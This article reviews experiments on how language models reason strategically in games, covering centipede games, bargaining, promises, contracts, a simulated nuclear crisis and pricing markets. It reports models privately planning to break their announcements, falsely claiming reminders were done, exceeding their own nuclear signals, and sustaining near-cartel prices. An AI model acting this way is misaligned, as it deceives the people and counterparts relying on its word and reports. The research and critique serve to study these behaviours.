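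GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took with near certainty at most nodes. Taking is the backward-induction strategy, but a model that takes the larger share whenever it can would do the same without looking ahead. Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, along with GPT-5.4 Mini, also passed the comprehension test from the human experiment less than 23 percent of the time. The other five models, including Gemma 4 31B, passed it more than 97 percent of the time.

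GPT-5.1, by contrast, always passed in the fair-end version, even at node 6, where Player B gives up at least 40 points by passing and there is no reply left to anticipate. This looks more like a preference for equal shares than a prediction. In the zero-end version, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game. The versions differ only in the final payoff, so any difference at an earlier node means that the ending affected the decision. GPT-5.1 was the furthest from the equilibrium, but its behavior may be the best evidence in the study that a model looked ahead.

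GPT-5.4, released less than six months after GPT-5.1, always took from node 3 onward. This is the most profitable play from node 3 against the people in the zero-end experiment, but it ends the fair-end game too early. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B were less likely to take at node 4 in both versions and at node 6 in the fair-end version. The ending made little difference to how most models played.

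A third ending would test backward induction more directly. If a pass at node 6 gave both players 200, B would pass there because 200 is more than 180, A would pass at node 5 because 200 is more than 150, and the same comparison would favour passing at every earlier node. A model that solves the game backward should therefore switch from taking to passing at node 1, while a model that takes out of habit should still take.

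Saponara and colleagues also tried giving the models human preferences. Social Value Orientation measures how much weight a person puts on another's payoff, based on six choices about how to divide points. The researchers took 56 sets of answers from the human experiment, told the model that each set reflected its own preferences or those of the participant it was predicting, and averaged the results, weighting each set by how common it was.

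More generous profiles generally made a model less likely to take, except at node 6 of the zero-end version, where passing would hurt both players. The average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human rate fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version. Even then, a player who tossed a coin at every node came closer to the human zero-end results than six of the eight models did.

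The models could therefore turn a stated preference into a suitable move, which is useful for simulating people. But because the instructions supplied the preference and told the models to act on it, the improvement is weak evidence that they anticipated the other player's moves.

### Reading depth from a stopping point

Researchers often use the point where a player stops to estimate how many steps ahead it reasoned. A simple version of the method assumes that a level-0 player passes half the time at every node, and that each higher-level player gives the best reply to the level just below. In the six-node game, the payoffs then produce these stopping points, whichever ending applies.

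| Level | A takes at | B takes at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 5 | Node 4 |
| 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
| 3 | Node 3 | Node 2 |
| 4 | Node 1 | Node 2 |

At level 1, for example, A expects passing at node 3 to yield 95 points, the average of 40 and 150, so A passes rather than taking a certain 90. At level 2, A expects B to take at node 4, which would leave A with 40, so A takes at node 3.

A stopping point alone is weak evidence of how deeply a player reasoned. Stopping at node 3 fits both level 2 and level 3, as well as a player who could solve the whole game but correctly expects people to pass at node 2. A greedy player who never looks ahead takes at node 1 and looks like level 4. GPT-5.1's fair-end play fits no level above zero, because passing at nodes 5 and 6 is never a best reply for a player who wants only money. To infer depth of reasoning, an evaluator therefore has to know what the player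 expects from its opponent and whether it cares about anything besides its own payoff.

In move-by-move play, each player decides only when its turn comes, so the experimenter never learns what it would have done had the game continued. The strategy method, which Selten pioneered, collects those choices too by having every player state a full plan in advance.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods in six centipede games with 192 people. In one version of the strategy method, players picked one of four plans: take at their first, second or third turn, or never take. In a fuller version, they chose what to do at all three turns, including any that their own earlier choices ruled out. The average stopping point, counting a game that nobody ended as 7, was 4.00 with the four plans and 3.86 with each of the other two methods.

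In the theory that Hu and colleagues tested, the difference comes from the number of options. Someone choosing at random takes at the first turn half the time in move-by-move play, but only a quarter of the time when picking from four plans. More sophisticated players who expect some opponents to choose at random then also have a reason to wait longer. The effect in the experiment was small but statistically significant. It did not vary across games in the way the theory predicted, and Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary mistakes also contribute.

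Move-by-move play revealed a complete plan in only 730 of 1,152 cases, because the opponent often ended the game first. An earlier survey that Hu and colleagues cite covered 29 comparisons between the strategy method and move-by-move play across many kinds of games. It found no difference in 16 of them, a clear difference in four and mixed evidence in the other nine.

The October study covered every node with separate prompts, as the strategy method does, but the models never stated a plan. A model that always takes would never reach node 5, but in the prompt for that node, it had already passed twice. Its answer shows how it plays after moves it would not have made, which is useful for testing subgame perfection, but not whether it could have planned the whole sequence from node 1. An evaluator could test that by asking for a full plan in one prompt. Having the model play an actual opponent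 would show whether it changes its plan after seeing the opponent pass.

### Changes between generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in April on 38 games, including centipede games with six and ten nodes. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, while nine frontier models played only against fixed programs.

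The article combines the two centipede games with two number-guessing games and a money-request game into a score for strategic depth, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. In all three pairs that Affonso compared, the model that reasoned before answering scored higher than its non-reasoning counterpart.

It is unclear how much of this reflects backward induction. In the centipede games, only taking at the equilibrium node counts as correct, so a model loses credit if it passes because it correctly expects the other player to pass. The published solution to the money-request game is also wrong. Two players each ask for between $11 and $20, and the lower request wins. The article gives $15 each as the equilibrium, but either player could then gain by asking for $14, and the incentive to undercut ends only at $11.

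The changes between generations appeared in a separate group of ten cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, then rose to 48 percent for GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The last of the ten rounds provides more evidence about looking ahead. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, when the opponent could no longer respond. Backward induction would extend that logic to every earlier round, but defecting throughout can earn far fewer points. One of the opponents was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, defecting only in round 10 earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 14 for defecting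 in every round.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction.

### Dividing a shrinking pie

Alternating-offers games can distinguish anticipation from a habit of fairness more clearly. In a two-round game over $100, A proposes first, and if B refuses, B makes the final proposal over whatever money remains. A therefore has to offer B about that remaining amount. A should offer $40 and keep $60 if a refusal would leave $40, but offer $80 and keep $20 if it would leave $80.

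The best opening offer rises dollar for dollar with the money left after a refusal. A proposer that always offers half offers $10 more than necessary in the first case and makes an offer that B should refuse in the second. An evaluator could change only the second-round amount and check whether the opening offer changes by the same amount.

The available evidence on models comes from longer games. Affonso's version had five rounds and a penalty for delay, but the article doesn't report its results separately. Average demands in the study's bargaining games ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total and were not clearly related to how often a model cooperated elsewhere.

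*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) used haggling games in which waiting did not shrink the gains from a deal. Buyer and seller could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, every model playing the buyer opened at $225,000, while people opened near the middle. A low opening bid can be sensible when delay carries no penalty, so this doesn't show that the models failed to think about the seller. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini made a clearer mistake as sellers by revealing early on the lowest price they would accept.

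In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a rule-based program in the GLEE Competition, where it bargained with people, AI agents and the organizers' own programs. Delay did have a cost in these games, because each player's money lost value every round, at a rate specific to that player.

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein solved the alternating-offers game with no final round. *Information Bargaining* (2025) uses the formula (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) for the proposer's share, where *a* and *b* are the fractions of value that the proposer and the responder keep from one round to the next. If the proposer loses 5 percent per round and the responder 20 percent, the responder should accept 17 percent. If the responder loses nothing by waiting, it should hold out for everything.

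Srivastava and Aqlan estimated the lowest share that opposing AI agents would accept when the program lost 5 percent per round. In one common setting, the median was 28 percent for agents that lost 20 percent per round and 51 to 52 percent for agents that lost nothing. The more patient agents held out for more, but the difference was much smaller than the formula recommends. The comparison with the formula is rough because these games had a known last round and some of the agents may have followed fixed rules.

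Earlier GLEE games between language models also tended to settle near an even split. In a game with an even number of rounds, the second player makes the last proposal, and backward induction can leave the first player with under 40 percent. Srivastava and Aqlan's program initially opened such games by proposing less than half for itself. They call this their largest design error, because opponents would usually have accepted about half.

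In replays of old games, the program's percentile rank fell by about 5 to 8 points when it used only equilibrium strategies, even when the records fixed every move by the opponent. It fell by about as much when the program always split evenly. The best results came from combining backward induction with data on what opponents had accepted before.

Those opponents strongly favored an exact half. In games with hidden information and no stated last round, they accepted 83 percent of opening offers of 50 percent, but only 61 percent of offers of 48 percent. An opponent that only compared each offer with what it could get by waiting would have little reason to treat 50 and 48 percent so differently.

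## Promises, contracts and other commitments

In the bargaining games above, an offer bound the player who made it. Language models that work as agents also state their plans and sign agreements, and they meet other agents that do the same. Experiments on this behaviour measure three abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is making a commitment that changes the follower's reply, as a leader does by visibly playing Down in the Up/Down game. The second is responding well to another player's commitment. The third is keeping one's word when nothing enforces it, which is closer to honesty than to strategy because a player can often gain by breaking its word.

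Most of the published experiments are about keeping one's word, and hardly any test whether a model can gain by committing itself.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, keep promises in six one-shot games, played in groups of three, four and five. Each model read the rules, an action it had supposedly announced to the group, and the actions the other players had announced. It then chose its action in private. The researchers assigned all the announcements, so every model faced the same situations.

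One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which everyone splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. In a group of five, a player who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains $5 of enjoyment and pays $1.20 more, for a net gain of $3.80. Each of the other four also pays $1.20 more.

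Shi and colleagues call a deviation profitable if it earns the model more than keeping its word would, assuming all the other players do what they announced. They also checked whether the deviation helped or hurt the group, using a measure chosen for each game, such as the size of the bill. The last column below shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when it was available.

| Deviation | Model's payoff | Group's result | Share of chances taken |
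|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Overall, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6 percent of situations, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A player that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and one time in six in the three games with six actions, so it would deviate in 66.7 percent of situations on average. GPT-5 mini deviated at exactly that rate at every group size. Seven of the nine models deviated less often, so their announcements seem to have had some influence on their actions.

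The average for selfish deviations combines games with very different results. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B took every chance to profit by deviating in the Diner's Dilemma and in Public Goods, a game about contributing to a shared pool. In both games, a player who profits by deviating always does so at the group's expense.

In Weakest Link, each player earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group minus $2 times its own effort, so the best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini deviated in 83 percent of these situations, and every deviation was win-win. A player that believed the other players' announcements and ignored its own would produce this pattern.

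These results are not strong evidence that the models are willing to deceive. The models never chose to make a promise, the game ended after one move, and the instructions told them to maximize their payout. Another AI model rated most of the explanations for broken announcements as not acknowledging the break. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an omission doesn't show that the model failed to notice the break.

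### Promises that the models made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) used the same six games and let the models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, a model privately planned what to do and what to say, heard the announcements of the players before it, made its own, and then privately chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of them. The researchers ran each combination of game and group 20 times.

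The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

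No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. In the cells with the highest deviation rates, the models had privately planned more than 90 percent of their deviations, meaning that they planned one action, announced another and then followed the plan. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everyone suffers, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its deviations and usually changed its choice after the announcements.

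The plans are the models' own reports and may not reflect what drove their choices. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Breaking an announcement was sometimes harmless. In the all-Llama groups, the players announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned an average of $2.99, close to the $3.00 that everyone gets when all five order the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 players all ordered the expensive dish and got $2.00 each. Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of this game and only 6 percent in the second. It became more honest but no more cooperative, because it mostly stopped promising the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one, so its payoff stayed at $2.00.

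Evidence that models understand announcements differently comes from the mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82, while the others averaged $2.37. Among four Opus agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so a player who orders the cheap dish always earns $5 less than one who orders the expensive dish. The gaps of $1.55 and $2.60 therefore mean that Llama ordered the cheap dish about 31 percentage points more often than the GPT-5.2 agents and 52 points more often than the Opus agents. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding and that GPT-5.2 and Opus do not.

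There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. Llama also ordered the cheap dish almost every time in its own groups, where the other players had announced the expensive one, so it may just favour the cheap dish. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the others, according to the paper's appendix. An experimenter could settle the matter by scripting the other four players, varying only what they announce, and seeing whether Llama's order changes.

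The study measures whether models do what they say they will do, and it gives some indirect evidence on how they respond to other players' statements. Every condition included announcements, so the study can't show whether announcing anything changed what the other players did. Taylor and Bergen's matching pennies experiment comes closer to answering that question, since many of their models misstated their action more often when the opponent could still react.

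Writing a promise down as a contract does not seem to be enough to make agents keep it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (August 2026) had agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language and carry them out. The agents broke the contracts when it was convenient, and they got less value from negotiating than a simple program that makes concessions.

### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

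A model may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes an empty commitment when it says "I will remind you tomorrow."

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders and callbacks in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 percent of responses, sometimes by falsely claiming that the job was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 percent, but it also labelled the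 responses, including its own.

The setup with a scheduler is the most relevant to commitment, because calling the scheduler makes the promised action happen without any further decision by the model. Every model sometimes made a promise without calling the scheduler. Telling the open-weight models what they could and could not do cut their failures nearly in half when the request was impossible, but made no difference when a scheduler was available.

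This study doesn't measure strategy because nobody in it has opposing interests. But a leader would struggle to use commitment if it couldn't tell which of its statements would take effect.

### Responding to the other side's commitment

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) tests models as the follower. The benchmark contains 1,535 short high-stakes scenarios with the structure of standard games. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. One treatment added a passage saying that the other side had signed a binding contract to take a particular action, with monitoring and heavy penalties. In another, the other side had only sent a message saying that it intended to take that action. The action was always the one that leads to a good outcome for both sides together. Six models answered, including Claude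 Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

How a follower should respond to a commitment depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, a follower should join a partner who has committed to hunting the stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower who cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever the other player has committed to. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, so a follower should go straight if the other driver is committed to swerving.

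The benchmark's main score is the share of cases that end with the highest total payoff, and it doesn't distinguish good followers from bad ones. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. The share of outcomes that are Nash equilibria rose by 10 points with contracts and 8 with messages, which suggests that the models responded to both. The largest improvement in the main score, 31 points, came from a separate treatment in which a mediator recommended an action, but the recommended action was usually the one that the score rewards.

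Chicken shows the reaction most clearly. Crashes rose from 6 percent of games without any added passage to 26 percent with a stated intention and 38 percent with a contract. Cobben and colleagues describe this as the treatments backfiring. A crash is bad for the pair, but going straight is the right reply for a player who believes that the other will swerve. The crashes happened because each player was told that the other would swerve, and nothing bound either of them to do so. A real contract would have made at least one of them swerve.

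The models went straight more often after a contract than after a message, as they should if they know that a message isn't binding. However, the comparison is confounded because the passages also differ in other ways. For example, the message mentions the other side's values. An announced swerve is also fairly believable in Chicken, because a driver who plans to go straight risks a crash if the other driver expects a swerve.

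The Up/Down game would better separate commitment from announcement, because a follower should play Right if the leader has made a binding choice of Down but Left if the leader has only announced it.

### One-sided and conditional commitments

In a formal commitment game, players can restrict their own choices before they act. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Renou introduced in 2009. Each player first commits to a subset of its actions, possibly all of them. The players then see one another's commitments and choose from their remaining actions.

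In a Stag Hunt, a commitment by one player can be enough to get both to cooperate. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare always gets 3. A hunter who doesn't trust the other to hunt the stag will choose the hare. If one hunter visibly gives up the option of hunting hares, the other gets 4 by joining the stag hunt and 3 by hunting a hare, so both hunt the stag.

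In a prisoner's dilemma, no one-sided commitment leads to cooperation. These payoffs come from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one player commits to cooperating, the other earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it defects and the committed player gets 0. Conditional commitments avoid this, because each player commits to cooperate only if the other makes the same commitment. If both commit, each gets 2, but if one refuses, the other is no longer bound, so both defect and each gets 1.

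Zhu and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three stages. Each agent proposes its own action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the whole plan. The plan takes effect only if everyone commits; otherwise, each agent chooses freely. They prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under this procedure. Their experiments used agents that learned by trial and error, not language models, so the results don't show what a language model would do when deciding whether to commit.

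In an April study, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on four social dilemmas. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the models defected throughout. Among the capable models, contracts and mediators produced more cooperation than repeated play or a reputation system did.

The mediator in this study acts for any player who delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. A plan such as "cooperate if both players delegate, and otherwise defect" is a conditional commitment. A contract changes the payoffs by moving money between the players. Suppose both players in the table above agree that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

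Accepting such a contract takes some understanding of how the other player will respond, but a model that accepts every contract would score just as well. To detect such a model, an evaluator would have to include contracts that it should refuse. Writing a contract may also be harder than accepting one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026) found that agents that negotiated and signed their own terms did poorly when the players were in unequal positions.

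Programs can also make conditional commitments. In *open-source games*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting, so a program can be written to cooperate only if the other will cooperate in return. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about such programs. The models also wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

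### Signing or declining a contract

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models distinguish binding terms from non-binding ones. In its experiment, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product. This creates what economists call the hold-up problem: once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer next to nothing, and the seller does no better by refusing.

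One remedy is an option contract, under which the buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can let it lapse and offer its own price, so adapting no longer guarantees the seller $7,000.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles, with instructions to maximize profit. The human results come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

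| Terms | People: seller adapted | Models: seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Non-binding reference price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price, sale guaranteed | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Option | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |

The two kinds of option differ only in whether the buyer can walk away from the stated price, so the comparison is a fixed-payoff design for commitment. The difference between 0 and 100 percent is the largest possible. The sellers had to anticipate what the buyer would do after they spent the money. A rule such as "adapt if there is a firm option" does not explain their choices, because when Yao and colleagues set new option prices that made adapting unprofitable, only one of the 185 sellers who faced the choice still adapted.

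Either player could also refuse to sign, which left both with nothing. Every buyer rightly turned down the fixed price, because a seller with a guaranteed sale has no reason to adapt the product, and the buyer would pay $15,000 for something worth $10,000. Buyers could not go ahead without a contract. If they could have, they should have declined the ordinary option too, because it leaves the buyer with $7,000, while a buyer without a contract can get the unadapted product for almost nothing and gain about $10,000.

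No published experiment seems to have let a language model choose between buying a one-sided binding commitment and continuing without one. The hold-up game could test this with a small change. At an option price of $11,000, the seller would still adapt and the buyer would gain $11,000, so a buyer that understands commitment should choose the option over having no contract. At $15,000, it should choose no contract.

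The Up/Down game allows a simpler test. Before a game in which the follower can't see the leader's move, the evaluator offers the leader a device that locks in its choice and shows it to the follower. The device raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2, so the leader should buy it at 0.5 and refuse it at 1.5. The leader should pay nothing for a device that only announces its choice, or for any device if Left gives the follower a higher payoff whatever the leader does.

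## Simulated crises and markets

A model deciding whether to sign an option contract makes one choice with known payoffs. Researchers have also put models in charge of a simulated country or business for dozens of turns and had them explain each move in writing. These simulations are closer to real bargaining and pricing, but the best move is much harder to identify.

### A nuclear crisis tournament

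In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a known deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal was a nonbinding public statement of what it would do. The action came from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher.

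King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* leads with the finding that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios. That rate is a poor measure of anticipation, because the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated more.

Both sides acted at the same time, so the tournament had no first mover in the game-theoretic sense. Payne reports a modest "first-mover advantage", but the term here refers to the side that the scenario made the aggressor. That side won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which could easily be due to chance.

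The paper is inconsistent about when the models saw each other's signals. One appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to another, neither side saw the other's signal until the turn was over. If the second description is right, a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the current turn and could only affect the sender's reputation.

The table shows how Claude's actions compared with its signals. The rows appear to group turns by the level of the action.

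| Level of action | Matched the signal | Below the signal | Above the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (over 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exceeded its signals when the stakes were high. But grouping turns by the size of the action automatically produces some of this pattern, because there is more room for a signal to fall below a very high action than above it. The paper doesn't report how often a given signal preceded a high action, which an opponent would need to know.

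Accidents may also have inflated the last column. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 signalling 725 and acting at 1,000.

### Why opponents did not adapt

Claude's opponents could see its signals and actions from the last five turns, with large mismatches between the two flagged. The worst mismatches stayed visible for longer. Payne notes that the opponents still failed to adapt.

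Weak anticipation is one possible reason, since GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' actions by an average of 43 points across the tournament. But it also accurately wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", and still chose restraint. A player that foresees escalation but wants to avoid nuclear war can behave just like one that doesn't foresee it. The best response to Claude is also unclear, because matching its escalation would have protected territory but destroyed more of both sides' forces and risked accidents.

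GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its average action was 78 in the open-ended games and 200 in those with deadlines. An opponent can't retaliate after the last turn before a deadline, so a player that has held back for fear of retaliation should escalate on that turn. But a player about to lose also has a reason to gamble. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and in one with a deadline, the leaders were told that "all options must be considered".

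In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear power in the final round of a game against a country that could not retaliate. Touchent ran each version of the prompt 30 times per model, and GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of the runs. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing but never when the sides were level or its side was ahead, and the threat of retaliation can't explain that restraint.

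The language of the prompt also mattered. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with an English prompt and 17 percent with a Japanese one, although the strategic situation was identical.

Touchent's game is too different from Payne's for us to subtract one result from the other, the way we can subtract dictator gifts from ultimatum offers. A fairer comparison would be to repeat Payne's games against an opponent that follows a fixed script, and to tell the model that the opponent is scripted.

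### Talk of commitment and credibility

Payne also counted how often the models' written reasoning touched on Schelling's ideas.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Turns that treat unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

Payne describes such reasoning as spontaneous, but the instructions asked every model to assess its opponent's credibility on every turn and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The counts therefore partly reflect the instructions.

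The models could write about commitment, but the game gave them no way to bind themselves to a future action, so they could only make announcements and build a reputation. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of 285 conditional threats. Payne gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat, so the threats may have had no effect.

The tournament was also small, as Payne acknowledges. This matters because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and in a long game one different answer can alter every later turn. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

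### Attack rates when the end is known

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game from international relations and changed one feature at a time. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking alone is best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

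In the basic version, the players didn't know how many rounds there would be. The other versions added a third player, announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let players post messages that everyone could read from the next round on. Each model played 20 games of each version. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack, calculated from the totals and differences that Chupilkin reported in May.

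| | Unknown length | Three players | Ten rounds announced | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

When the players were told the number of rounds, Sonnet's games went from never ending in an attack to always ending in one, even though the players' ranking of the outcomes had not changed. Backward induction was the main argument in 27 percent of the models' written explanations in this version, compared with 1 percent in the basic version. This is good evidence that knowing when the game would end changed how the models looked ahead.

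An early attack is not evidence that the models found the right move. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, play continues after a defection, but here an attack ends the game and both players lose any later payoffs. Suppose each round pays 4 for attacking alone, 3 for mutual peace, 2 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked while doing nothing. Both players should attack in round 10, the last round. In round 9, though, a player who expects the other to do nothing gets 4 by attacking and 5 by waiting (3 in that round and 2 in the last). Peace until round 10 is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium worth 29 points to each player, while attacking in round 1 earns at most 4.

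Even so, 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in round 1. That would be correct play if the players received a single payoff based on how the game ended, but the prompt doesn't specify the payoff rule. Gemini's explanation described attacking from the start as the unique subgame-perfect strategy. This claim may have come from the standard result for the ordinary repeated game.

It is also unclear why attacks fell from 52 of 80 games to 34 when the models could send messages, because all but one attack in each version came in round 1, before anyone could read a message. The models may have expected messages to support peace later, which would be a form of anticipation, or the mention of public messages may have made the game sound friendlier. Chupilkin could test this by telling the models that only the experimenter will read the messages.

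### Leading a price

Pricing games have clearer benchmarks. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, September 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each market had four firms, run by four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each. In every period, the firms set prices simultaneously after seeing everyone's prices from the last 20 periods.

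Each unit costs 1 to make. If every firm maximizes its own profit for the period, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. In a cartel, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. Lee's profit index is 0 at the competitive profit of 0.08 and 1 at the cartel profit of 0.20.

Gemini led the market towards high prices, with every Gemini firm opening at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed theirs. On the index, markets averaged 0.24 with only DeepSeek firms, 0.72 with only Gemini firms and 0.73 with two of each. The mixed markets' score is well above 0.48, the average of the two single-model markets, but the gap is not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Within the mixed markets, the two models' profits clearly differed.

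| Market | Average prices | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.09 and 2.07 | 0.88 and 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.85 and 1.79 | 0.59 and 0.87 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.59 and 1.53 | 0.27 and 0.39 |

DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and both earned more than Gemini. GPT-5 nano kept changing its price and earned less than whichever model it shared a market with. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, but the order was otherwise the same.

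Gemini may have been right to lead even though it earned less than the followers. It earned 0.59 alongside DeepSeek, well above the 0.24 that DeepSeek firms averaged among themselves. Judging the choice would require knowing what Gemini would have earned from a lower price in the same market, which Lee did not test.

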